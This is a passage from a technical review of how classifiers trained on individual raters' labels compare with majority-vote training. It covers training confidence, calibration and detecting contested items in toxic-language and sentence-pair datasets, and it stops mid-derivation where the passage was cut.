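None of the methods in the table can predict how a particular newcomer differs from other people before that person has labelled anything. AART could give each newcomer a vector of zeros, the value its penalty pulls everyone's vector towards, but its prediction for a given item would then be the same for every newcomer. Ren and colleagues cite earlier work by Golazizian and colleagues, who train shared heads on an initial group of raters and then adapt the model to each new rater from a few examples. This makes it easier to add people,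 though each of them still has to label something.

Researchers can also describe raters by attributes such as age, gender or politics, as jury learning does, so that the model can guess a new rater's answer from those of similar people. Xu and Jurgens report mixed evidence for this. When researchers have given language models both demographic details and labels from known raters, the models seem to have relied more on those raters' individual habits than on group patterns, which are all a model can use for a rater it has never seen.

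## Does Multi-GT training make a model more confident where raters disagree?

Studies of Multi-GT methods mostly score the labels a model predicts. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, instead examined how much probability a model gives to the recorded labels during training. They reported that models trained on majority labels have low confidence on items where raters disagree, and that DisCo, the rater-specific model described earlier, has higher confidence in some of the labels that a majority vote discards. Other work supports the first finding. The second holds only for items that Anand and colleagues selected in a particular way, and the selection alone could produce much of the result.

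### Training confidence and Data Maps

The measure of confidence comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, who proposed a tool called Data Maps for finding problem items in large datasets. After each epoch, the program notes the probability p_e(y_i) that the model gives to the recorded label y_i of item i. Over E epochs,

confidence_i = (1/E) Σ_e p_e(y_i),

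variability_i = √[ (1/E) Σ_e (p_e(y_i) − confidence_i)² ].

Training confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation. In most other work, "confidence" means the probability a model gives to its own top prediction. The two can differ sharply. For example, a model that is consistently 95% sure of "not offensive" has a training confidence of 0.05 if the recorded label is "offensive".

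Three invented items, each followed for five epochs, illustrate the regions of a Data Map:

| Probability of the recorded label, by epoch | Training confidence | Variability | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Easy to learn |
| 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.22 | Ambiguous |
| 0.10, 0.15, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.04 | Hard to learn |

An item usually ends up in the hard-to-learn region because it resembles many others with a different label. If thousands of friendly greetings are labelled "not offensive" and one is labelled "offensive", the model learns from the thousands and keeps giving the odd label a low probability. Low confidence with low variability is therefore a plausible sign of a labelling mistake. Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this by deliberately flipping some labels, which lowered confidence on those items. They also checked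 flagged items by hand and found that 67% in one dataset and 76% in another were "mislabeled or ambiguous".

But a mislabelled item and an ambiguous one need different treatment. For the phrase that six of ten raters find offensive, a model trained on majority votes by panels of three should settle near 0.67 for "offensive". The sentences labelled "not offensive" then have a confidence of about 0.33, which barely changes once the model has settled. A Data Map would show them as probable errors, although every rater was consistent. A developer who deleted them would leave the phrase labelled "offensive" everywhere and remove the remaining evidence that four raters disagreed.

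In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested whether automatic tools can tell mistakes from legitimate disagreement. Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one follows from the other, and explained each label. At least a month later they judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. By that standard, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. Existing error detectors, including two versions of Data Maps, were significantly worse at finding them than people or OpenAI's GPT models. The test was hard because all the pairs came from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed, but those are the items for which a developer would need the distinction.

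### Three datasets of toxic language

Anand and colleagues suspected that low confidence on contested items reflects a weakness of Single-GT training more than bad labels. They looked at three datasets:

| | Offensive tweets | Intent to offend | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,440 | 45,318 | 39,565 |
| Raters | 819 | 307 | 7,912 |
| Raters per text (mean) | 5 | 3.2 | 2.3 as published |
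| Labels per rater (mean) | 64 | 479 | 17 |
| Possible labels | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The tweets are about Covid-19, US presidential elections and Black Lives Matter. Mokhberian and colleagues used the same collection to test AART. The second dataset contains posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites, and raters marked whether each writer meant to offend. The third contains posts from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, labeled "hate speech", "neutral" or "supportive".

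One published figure for the hate-speech data cannot be right, because 7,912 raters supplying about 17 labels each would produce some 135,000 labels, or 3.4 per text. In the other two datasets, workloads varied widely between raters. The standard deviation of labels per rater is 139 for the tweets and 830 for intent to offend, both well above the mean, so a few raters supplied a large share of the labels. In the hate-speech data it is only 4, so almost nobody labelled many posts.

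For Single-GT training, Anand and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a text model similar to BERT, on one combined label per text. They trained both RoBERTa and DisCo for five epochs. They measured agreement as the share of a text's raters who chose the majority label. In an example from their slides, three of four raters label a text 1, so its agreement level is 0.75.

The combined label for hate speech came from a statistical model rather than a vote. Raters answered ten questions about each post, on matters such as insult, violence and dehumanisation, and the statistical model turned their answers into one continuous score. A score above 0.5 counted as hate speech, a score below −1 as supportive, and anything between as neutral. DisCo, however, learned each rater's answer to a single question, whether the post was hate speech, so its target on this dataset differed from that of the model trained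 on the combined label.

### Confidence falls as disagreement rises

With combined labels, training confidence correlated with rater agreement at 0.44 for the tweets, 0.37 for intent to offend and 0.45 for hate speech. These correlations are better described as moderate than as large, the term Anand and colleagues use, because agreement accounts for only 14 to 20% of the variation in confidence (the squares of the three figures). Swayamdipta and colleagues had noticed a similar link in data on whether one sentence follows from another.

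The labels partly reflect how much the raters agreed, which the model never saw. For the example phrase, 24 of the 120 possible panels are unanimous, and 20 of those choose "offensive". The other 96 panels split, and only 60 of them choose that label. A model that always gives "offensive" a probability of 0.67 has an average confidence in the panel's label of 0.61 when panels are unanimous and 0.54 when they split. Across a whole dataset, undisputed phrases would strengthen this correlation between confidence and agreement, because their panels would always be unanimous and the model's confidence would be near 1.

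Later studies found the same pattern. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) trained BERT on majority labels for HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts with three raters each. The model was 80% accurate on test posts where the raters had agreed and 58% accurate where they had not. In the digit experiments of *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, average training confidence on the ambiguous images was 0.92 when raters were unanimous and 0.73 when they were not.

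A correlation of 0.4 still leaves many exceptions. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares several image classifiers with several raters and identifies images on which the raters disagree but the classifiers all agree. A developer who looks for contested items by low model confidence will miss such images and pick up others that are merely mislabelled or hard.

### What happened with DisCo

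DisCo predicts each rater's label separately, so a tweet with five raters has five training confidences. Anand and colleagues asked whether this would help with the items that were hard for the Single-GT model.

Multi-GT training did not weaken the link between confidence and agreement over the full datasets. The correlations were 0.46 for the tweets, 0.44 for intent to offend and 0.51 for hate speech, slightly higher than before. DisCo also gave clearly lower confidence to minority judgements than to labels that matched the majority. Anand and colleagues suggest that some minority judgements are noise, and that DisCo's architecture may not be well suited to learning the others.

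A model that had learned how raters split on each item, but nothing about individual raters, would produce the same pattern. On a 3-2 split it would give the two labels 0.6 and 0.4, so its average confidence in the five recorded labels would be 0.52. The average would be 0.68 for a 4-1 split and 1 for a unanimous panel. Confidence therefore rises with agreement, and minority labels always get less confidence than majority labels. This link would disappear only if the model could predict each rater's answer almost perfectly, and DisCo was evidently far from doing so.

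Anand and colleagues also looked only at texts for which the Single-GT model's training confidence was below 0.5. For these texts, the order reversed. In all three datasets, DisCo was significantly more confident in minority judgements than in labels that matched the majority (p ≤ 0.0001). They conclude that DisCo can extract valuable information from labels that a majority vote throws away. Where DisCo was most confident in a minority judgement, they suspect the majority label was wrong.

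The gain appears only in this subset. Across all contested texts, the model was still less confident in minority judgements than in majority labels. The abstract's claim of improved confidence for "the high-disagreement instances" is therefore broader than the result.

### Would a model that ignored the raters do the same?

Anand and colleagues do not discuss a simpler explanation for the reversal. With only two labels, if the Single-GT model gives the majority label a probability of 0.3, it already gives the minority label 0.7. The texts with a confidence below 0.5 are therefore those on which that model, on average over its training, favoured the minority label, even though its training data included no minority judgements of those texts.

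Suppose three of five raters call a tweet offensive and the Single-GT model gives that label 0.3. A second model, trained on the same kinds of tweet, receives the raters' identities but ignores them. It might well give "offensive" 0.3 too, so its confidence would be 0.3 for each of the three majority labels and 0.7 for each of the two minority labels. Anand and colleagues observed this reversal, which could arise even if the model had learned nothing about individual raters. On texts where the Single-GT model gave the majority label more than 0.5, the second model would also be more confident in the majority labels, which matches the overall pattern.

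If the Single-GT model's low confidence had been an accident of one training run, DisCo would have returned to the usual order. It did not, which suggests that something in the wording of these texts pulls both models towards the minority label. This could help find doubtful majority labels, but it concerns the texts and need not involve the raters' views.

Showing that DisCo raised confidence in minority judgements requires comparing its probability for the minority label with the Single-GT model's probability for the same label. If both models give it 0.7, there is no improvement. The published comparison is between two groups of labels within DisCo, so it doesn't show how much of the apparent gain was already present in the Single-GT model.

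With three labels, the majority label's probability does not determine the probabilities of the other two. If it is 0.3, the other two labels share the remaining 0.7, and if it is 0.45, the majority label may still be the model's first choice. The reversal in the hate-speech data is therefore less inevitable, but it is hard to interpret because the two models' targets differ. The score based on ten questions could put a post in one category while most raters' direct answers put it in another. In such cases, the two models may differ because they learned to predict different things.

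### Other differences between the two models

Anand and colleagues measured confidence on the training items. Each text-rater pair occurs only once, so a model with enough capacity and training could memorise its label. High confidence in a dissenter's recorded label therefore does not imply that the model could predict how that person would react to a new text. Averaging over all five epochs reduces this problem, because memorisation mostly happens late in training, but does not remove it.

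DisCo also trains on each text once per rater in every epoch, so over five epochs it trained on each tweet 25 times, while the Single-GT model trained on it five times. More repetition usually raises a model's confidence in the recorded labels, whatever the training target.

The architectures also differ. The Single-GT model was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, while DisCo, in its original form by Weerasooriya and colleagues, takes as input a fixed 384-number summary of each text from a separate encoder. DisCo also trains on each text's spread of labels, which includes minority judgements, so it could become more favourable to those judgements without using any rater's identity. A soft-label model trains on the same spread and might have shown the same gain.

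### Different labels for the same text

Anand and colleagues also ran a test that avoids the selection problem. For each contested text, they changed only the rater's identity and counted how many different labels DisCo predicted with a confidence above 0.5. A two-label model that ignores identities cannot give both labels a confidence above 0.5 for the same text, because the two probabilities sum to 1.

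In the two datasets with two labels, DisCo gave only one label more than 0.5 on over half of the contested texts. On a smaller but notable share, it gave more than 0.5 both to one rater's label and to another rater's opposite label. In the hate-speech data, it learned a single label for more than 75% of the contested texts and several labels for only about 12%. These results are the paper's best evidence that DisCo distinguishes between raters, but they also suggest that its ability to do so is limited.

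The threshold of 0.5 is low for two labels. If DisCo gives "offensive" 0.52 for one rater and 0.48 for another, it counts as having confidently learned both views of the text. For a borderline text, a small difference in the raters' general strictness would be enough to produce this result. Memorisation could also inflate the count, since these were training items.

Anand and colleagues attribute the weak hate-speech result to the small number of labels per rater. This is plausible, because a model can learn little about a person's outlook from 17 labels. But the hate-speech data also has three possible labels, a different question and fewer raters per text than the tweets, and any of these could matter. Cutting the intent-to-offend data to 17 labels per rater would test the explanation directly, by showing whether the share of texts with several learned labels falls to a similar level.

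More labels may not be enough if all raters share one model. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trained models to reproduce individual raters' labels and explanations on two sentence-pair tasks, with hundreds of examples per rater. One version gave each rater an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Another used a single model given the rater's identity, as DisCo does, and was substantially worse at distinguishing between raters.

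The F1 scores do not settle whether DisCo is the better model either. They are weighted averages over the labels, with common labels counting for more:

| Dataset | Single-GT | DisCo |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Intent to offend | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Hate speech | 0.68 | 0.75 |

DisCo tied on the tweets and did slightly worse on intent to offend. It led by seven points on hate speech, but there it predicted raters' direct answers while the other model predicted categories derived from the score, so the lead may mean only that the direct answers are easier to predict. Anand and colleagues report these results to show that both models had learned their tasks, and do not specify whether DisCo was scored on individual labels or on one answer per text. Individual labels are harder to predict, so equal scores would be impressive only if DisCo was scored on those.

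### Experiments that change only the labels

No direct replication of the DisCo comparison seems to have appeared by late 2026. But several studies have changed the training labels while keeping the architecture fixed, which removes one of the main uncertainties.

*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* comes closest to testing this. It uses Data Maps to compare training on majority labels with training on soft labels from about six raters per image. On contested images in the ambiguous set, average confidence in the majority label was 0.73 with majority labels and 0.61 with soft labels. On unanimous images it hardly changed (0.92 to 0.89). With soft labels, confidence also tracked raters' uncertainty more closely. For one of the three networks, the correlation between confidence and the share of raters who felt unsure went from −0.38 to −0.72,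 and the figures were nearly the same for ordinary handwritten digits.

The drop in confidence on contested images is expected with a soft-label loss. The study used small networks and pictures of digits, where people disagree because they cannot make out the image. People disagree about toxicity for other reasons, but the loss is calculated the same way whatever the reason.

Muhumuza and colleagues provide the best comparison for toxic language. They trained the same BERT encoder on majority labels, on soft labels, and with a separate head for each of 106 raters, averaging the heads' predictions. They measured confidence only on test posts where raters were split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and the model's answer differed from the majority label.

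| Training | Confidence when wrong | Accuracy on all contested posts |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 0.71 | 57.9% |
| Soft labels | 0.65 | 57.7% |
| One head per rater, averaged | 0.50 | 54.5% |

Both kinds of Multi-GT training made the model less confident in its wrong answers, but neither made it more accurate. The heads' low confidence has two possible explanations. An average of 0.50 for "hate speech" could come from one head giving 0.95 and another 0.05, which would mean the model has learned two firm and opposing views, or from both heads giving 0.50, which would mean it has learned neither. Some heads had as few as 50 training posts, so the second explanation is plausible. Anand and colleagues' count of texts with several learned labels would help distinguish the two, because it is based on individual predictions before any averaging.

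Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives in Play*, found that soft labels raised confidence on some tasks and lowered it on others. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's top prediction, averaged over all test items. With RoBERTa, soft labels raised average confidence from 93% to 98% for hate speech and from 80% to 98% for abusive language, but lowered it from 98% to 89% for irony and from 70% to 63% for the stance a document takes on a controversial topic. BERT's confidence changed in the same direction as RoBERTa's on every task. Muscato and colleagues attribute the lower confidence on irony and stance to the subjectivity of the texts.

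The increases are weak evidence that soft labels make a model more confident. On hate speech, BERT trained on majority labels had an accuracy of 91.5% and a macro F1 of 47.8, the same scores as always answering "not hate speech", so its confidence is little guide to how a working classifier would behave. On abusive language, RoBERTa's confidence rose by 18 points while its macro F1 fell from 61 to 49. The averages also mix contested items with unanimous ones, so a rise on the unanimous items could hide a fall on the contested ones.

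### An experiment that would settle it

The open question is whether a Multi-GT model becomes more confident in minority judgements because it has learned about the raters who made them. To answer it, researchers could train one architecture in four ways on the same texts:

- on majority labels;
- on soft labels, without identities;
- on raw judgements with the raters' true identities;
- on raw judgements with the identities shuffled among each text's raters.

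Shuffling preserves the spread of labels for each text and the number of labels from each rater, but breaks the link between raters and their answers. Each version should get the same number of training steps. The researchers would then measure the model's confidence on new texts for raters who appeared in the training data, including every contested text regardless of the Single-GT model's confidence.

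If a new tweet splits its raters 3-2, a model that has learned only the spread gives the minority label a probability of about 0.4 for every rater. A model that has learned how each rater labels might give it 0.7 for the two dissenters and 0.2 for the other three. The average is still 0.4, but each rater's actual label now gets a higher probability. If the version with shuffled rater identities did equally well, the improvement would have come from the texts. Researchers could also study texts on which Single-GT training has low confidence by selecting them with a separate Single-GT model and using that model's probability for the minority label as the starting point.

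Some existing results suggest that true identities would work better. Ren and colleagues' rater-specific model and AART both predicted individual labels better than models that ignored who the rater was, though Ren and colleagues' raters each supplied about 80 times as many labels as the average rater of the offensive tweets. Neither comparison included a separate result for minority judgements.

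## What should confidence mean when people are divided?

When a classifier returns 0.6 for "offensive", the number can stand for three different things. It can be the probability that a vote among the raters produces the label "offensive", the share of raters who would choose that label, or the probability that one named rater would choose it. On a unanimous item these coincide. On a contested item they can be far apart, and all of them can be correct at once. For the phrase that six of ten raters always find offensive and the other four never do, the correct values are:

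| Quantity | Value for "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Probability of the majority label, if all ten vote | 100% |
| Probability of the majority label, if a random three vote | 67% |
| Share of raters who choose the label | 60% |
| Probability that a named rater chooses the label | 100% for six raters, 0% for four |

A model that has learned these raters' labelling patterns well can predict each rater's label with certainty and still put the share at 60%. The number a developer needs depends on the use. Reproducing a labelling panel's decisions requires the probability of the majority label, while estimating how many readers will object requires the share. A filter that adapts to each user requires the probability for that person. Anand and colleagues compared two of these kinds of confidence, the Single-GT model's in majority labels and DisCo's in the labels of named raters.

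Confusing them greatly increases the loss. On the 3-2 split used earlier to compare losses, a prediction of 0.99 has an average log loss of 1.85 per raw judgement, against 0.67 for a prediction of 0.6. Nearly all of the 1.85 comes from the two dissenters, whose labels each have a loss of 4.61. A rater-specific model can do better than any single prediction for all five raters. If it gives each rater's actual label a probability of 0.9, the average loss falls to 0.11.

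### Calibration against majority labels

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of its predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|,

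where B_m is the set of items in bin m and N is the number of items overall. "Accuracy" here normally means agreement with the majority label.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tests this measure on an oracle, an imaginary classifier that outputs exactly the raters' shares. If the raters split 60 to 40 on each of 100 items, the oracle predicts the majority label every time with 60% confidence. Its accuracy against the majority label is 100%, so its ECE is 0.40. It could reach zero only by giving the majority label a probability of 1, which would misrepresent the raters.

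They then computed the oracle's ECE on about 1,500 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 judgements per pair. Its builders had picked pairs on which earlier raters were split. The oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, which matched the majority label only 74% of the time. Because the oracle always predicts the majority label, its ECE is the average share of raters who chose a different label.

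ECE against majority labels is still appropriate when a model's probabilities are meant to predict the majority label. Someone who knows that 60 of 100 raters chose a label should be certain that it is the majority label, so 0.6 is too low a probability for that prediction. But a low ECE against majority labels is little evidence that a model is calibrated to raters, meaning that its probabilities match the shares of raters who choose each label.

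Baan and colleagues compared the model's distribution with the raters' item by item, using half the sum of the absolute differences. If a model predicts 90% and 10% where the raters split 60 to 40, the distance is 0.3. They used this measure to test temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes every prediction less extreme without changing which label comes first. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from the raters only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. There were fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. Even after the correction, RoBERTa's errors were far larger than those of a prediction made from 20 of the 100 votes.

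The distance is only as reliable as the estimate of the raters' shares. That estimate is reliable with 100 votes per item, but with three votes the observed share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

### Correcting confidence after training

Developers choose T on a separate set of labelled items, normally using majority labels. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, argue that this makes T too low. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a model gives 0.95 to the majority label of an item on which the raters split 60 to 40. Fitting T to the majority label lowers it, because this moves the prediction towards 1, as in training, while fitting T to the raters' shares raises it, because this moves the prediction towards 0.6. If this were the only item, fitting to the shares would give a T of about 7.3. Majority labels therefore produce a lower T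 than shares do, provided the model's confidence on contested items is initially above the raters' share. Under further simplifying assumptions, Tao and colleagues show that the resulting error grows with the raters' disagreement.

Their measure is an ECE that counts a prediction as right if it matches the label of a randomly drawn rater:

| | No correction | T fitted to majority labels | T fitted to rater shares | T fitted to one random rater per item |
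|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ResNet-50) | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Sentence pairs (RoBERTa-Large) | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Sentence pairs (DeBERTa-v3) | 36.0% | 11.6% | 3.5% | 3.2% |

On the sentence pairs, again from ChaosNLI, a correction fitted to majority labels was much better than none. But in an artificial example where one cluster of items split the raters 70 to 30, one such correction, temperature scaling, reduced the error against majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% while raising the error against individual raters from 6.3% to 9.6%. More flexible corrections did little or no better when Tao and colleagues fitted them to majority labels, so the main problem is the choice of labels rather than the correction method. Two further benchmarks, of skin-disease images, supported the same conclusion, but their raters were simulated.

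The last column of the table shows the most useful result in practice. Fitting T takes only one judgement per item, as long as it comes from a randomly chosen rater and not from a vote. A single random label is a poor guide to one item, but T is a single constant fitted across 1,500 or more items, so the noise averages out. For developers who have only majority labels, Tao and colleagues offer a version that estimates the average disagreement from the model's own confidence. It reduced RoBERTa's error to 4.2%, but in one of the eight tests, on skin images, it reduced error only from 17.0% to 15.5%.

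However, a single temperature cannot separate contested items from unanimous ones. The T of 7.3 that turns 0.95 into 0.6 on the contested item would also turn 0.99 into 0.65 on an item that nobody disputes. ECE would not necessarily reveal the problem, even with randomly drawn raters. If 75% of raters on average chose the model's label, a model that gave 0.75 to every item would have a perfect ECE.

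### Scoring shares and named raters

Since 2021, a series of public competitions called Learning with Disagreements has given researchers common data for this problem. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which had two separately scored tasks: predicting the share of raters who chose each label, and predicting the labels that specific raters chose.

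The organisers scored predicted shares with measures that give a perfect prediction zero. These replaced cross-entropy, which stays above zero when raters disagree, even if the prediction is perfect. They used the Manhattan distance for labels with no order, adding up the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. They used the Wasserstein distance for ratings on a scale because it also counts how far apart the ratings are. If every rater gives a reply 6 out of 6 for sarcasm, predicting that they would all give it 5 produces a distance of 1, while predicting that they would all give it 1 produces a distance of 5. They scored predictions for named raters by the error rate or, on scales, by the average distance from the person's rating.

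The Manhattan distance has a drawback when panels are small. If one reader in five would object to a comment, a panel of three contains no objector 51% of the time. The prediction with the lowest expected distance is then 0, although the true share is 0.2, because the median outcome minimises the expected absolute difference. Expected cross-entropy is lowest at the average, 0.2. One of the two teams that tied for first place on irony shares had trained its models to minimise the absolute difference.

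Fifteen teams took part. The table compares the best score on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer. Lower scores are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Dataset | Raters | Shares: best | Shares: baseline | Named raters: best | Named raters: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, nine languages | 506 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 872 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
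| Paraphrases, scale of −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Sentence pairs (VariErr NLI) | 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

On irony, only the winning team predicted named raters significantly better than the baseline, and it got 29% of their labels wrong. Scores were far better with four raters, but the leading systems also used those raters' written explanations of their labels. An explanation can reveal much of the label, so these scores are weak evidence of how well systems would predict raters who supply only labels.

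The three best overall systems first predicted how named raters would respond, then derived the shares from those predictions. This suggests that modelling individuals can be a good way to predict the spread, though it doesn't always work. An extended version of DisCo did worse than the baseline on both tasks for all three datasets it was entered for. *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) compares five rater-aware models under the same settings and finds that their ranking changes from one measure to another. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition did not test predictions for new people.

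### Finding the contested items

A model with a good average score may still fail to identify which items divide people. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested for this on the Gab Hate Corpus with their rater-specific models. They multiplied the share of raters predicted to say "hate" by the share predicted to say "not hate", which gives 0 if all the predictions agree and 0.25 if they split evenly. This spread correlated better with the raters' actual disagreement than two common estimates from a model trained on majority labels. These were the model's output probability (softmax) and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the output varies. On GoEmotions, the multi-task heads also beat both estimates for every emotion, except joy when all 82 raters were included.

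The model trained on majority labels was at a disadvantage because its training data did not distinguish a 2-1 vote from a 3-0 vote. When the researchers trained an ordinary model to predict disagreement directly, its predictions correlated with the real disagreement at 0.47, about the same as for the heads. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on how much the raters disagreed, which does not require knowing who gave each label.

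The spread of the heads' predictions also gave some warning of mistakes, averaging 0.049 when their combined answer matched the majority label and 0.170 when it did not. With 18 heads, one dissenter gives a spread of 0.052 and four give 0.173. Some of this gap reflects the type of post. For posts the majority considered hateful, the average was nearly the same whether the model caught them (0.140) or missed them (0.141). The low average for correct answers comes mainly from harmless posts that the model rightly passed (0.040). A few errors had little or no spread.

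More recent results are less encouraging. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. For each dialect, the same three native speakers judged whether each comment was sexist, and the three disagreed on 34% of the comments overall. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic text models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways. The figures below are averages over the two models and the three dialects:

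| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One head per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 on majority labels | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Manhattan distance from rater shares (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| AUROC for finding contested comments | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested comment gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen unanimous one, so 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.59. On average, both kinds of Multi-GT training came slightly closer to the raters than majority-label training did, but the difference was statistically clear in only five of 16 comparisons. Neither was much better at finding the contested comments.

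Splitting the results by how much the raters agreed explains part of this. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved them further away on unanimous comments in six of the eight. A model that made less extreme predictions on every comment would produce this pattern. Suppose its probability of "sexist" drops from 0.95 to 0.80. If two of three raters said "sexist", the Manhattan distance falls from 0.57 to 0.27, but if all three did, it rises from 0.10 to 0.40. The heads had a smaller and less consistent effect.

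The two studies are not directly comparable. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues reported correlations. Most posts in their general sample were harmless, so recognising a post as possibly hateful already helps to predict disagreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga oversampled comments that were likely to be sexist, so this helps less in their data. With three raters, one changed vote can also turn a unanimous comment into a contested one, so no model could score close to 1. Bazaid and Zubiaga still offer the better guide to borderline material, because they report results for contested and unanimous comments separately.

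### How prompted language models err

Bazaid and Zubiaga also gave the comments to GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, along with the raters' definition of sexism and a few labelled examples. Its macro F1 on the combined test set was 0.80, compared with 0.77 for AraBERT trained on majority labels. The scores were similar, but the models made opposite mistakes. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were false alarms, depending on the test set, and it labelled as sexist more than half of the comments that only one rater considered sexist. It missed 3% to 11% of the comments that all three raters considered sexist, while the trained models missed 12% to 26%.

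One researcher sorted 245 errors by content. Of the 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised, 35 were on comments giving religious or modesty advice, such as that the hijab is an obligation, and 22 were on neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. All three raters had left 23 of those 35 comments unflagged, so agreement with a dissenting rater cannot explain most of these errors. The trained models more often missed statements that a wife's duty is to obey and generalisations within long comments.

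When Bazaid and Zubiaga instead asked GPT-5.6 Terra how many of three raters would say "sexist", its answers were closer to the raters' shares than those of any other model (a distance of 0.40 on the combined test set). But its AUROC for finding contested comments was 0.60, the same as the word-frequency classifier's. Smaller Arabic models handled the question poorly. Jais-2 answered "3" for almost every comment, and 958 of Fanar's 1,347 answers were above three, so they could not be shares of the three raters.

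### Sending contested cases to moderators

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues proposed using predicted disagreement to decide which posts a human moderator should see. In the Arabic results, AraBERT with soft labels marked 37% of comments in the combined test set as contested. Its F1 of 0.455 implies that about 42% of those were actually contested, compared with 31% of all comments. It also implies that moderators who reviewed only the marked comments would miss roughly half of the contested ones.

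A comment that most raters agree on can also be more worth reviewing than one that splits them evenly. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) sets the expected cost of leaving a comment up at C_fn × p and of removing it at C_fp × (1 − p), where p is the share of raters who call it toxic. Suppose the cost of leaving up a toxic comment (C_fn) is 4 and the cost of removing a harmless one (C_fp) is 1. Removal then has the lower expected cost whenever p exceeds 0.2. At p = 0.5, raters are evenly split, but removing the comment has an expected cost of only 0.5. At p = 0.2, most raters agree, but either decision has an expected cost of 0.8, so a moderator's time is better spent on that comment. This calculation treats the share of raters who object as the probability of harm, which is a policy choice rather than a measurement.

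Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments for which the share of raters choosing each label was known. The model's own confidence was useless for finding the quarter of comments with the most disagreement (an AUROC of 0.46). Yadav also asked the model six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat, and measured how undecided the answers were on average. This raised the AUROC to 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a word-frequency classifier trained on the same dataset. However, the model's own confidence was the better signal for reducing losses from decisions. The improvement in finding disagreement also depends heavily on the sample and the model. On 435 comments that Yadav used to compare several models, the AUROC rose only from 0.56 to 0.61, and the extra questions made the results worse for specialised toxicity detectors.

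Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, instead prompted GPT-5.4-Nano to judge 1,000 posts in five roles, with aims such as protecting free expression or preventing harm, and compared the verdicts and the similarity of the written reasons. Combining the two measures identified the posts with the most rater disagreement with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the split in verdicts alone and 0.61 for the model's stated confidence. They interpret similar reasons with opposite verdicts as a possible sign of a conflict of values, but the five roles come from one model, and the similarity of its explanations cannot show why people disagree. The method also needs five model calls per post. A small classifier using features of the same five answers did about as well (0.73) after training on only 200 posts with known rater disagreement.

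Human review does not end the disagreement either. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities over five years and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. If a system sends each contested comment to a single moderator, the outcome can depend on who receives it.

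## Is a minority judgement a perspective, a mistake or no settled view?

Suppose 100 raters judge a message and 50 call it offensive. They may hold firm, opposing views, or they may have no settled view and each in effect flip a coin. One judgement per rater can't distinguish these cases. Asking everyone again would, because raters with firm views always repeat their answers, while coin-flippers repeat theirs half the time.

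When raters split evenly, 50% is the right soft label whether they form two camps with settled views or answer at random. The difference matters much more for a rater-specific model, which can learn to predict every rater's answer only if there are two camps. If the raters answer at random, knowing who the rater is doesn't help, and a model that seems to have learned individual views has only memorised random answers.

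Most raters probably fall somewhere in between. Let p_i be the probability that rater i answers "offensive" on any one occasion. If memory plays no part, two answers from this rater agree with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)². Averaged over a large pool of raters,

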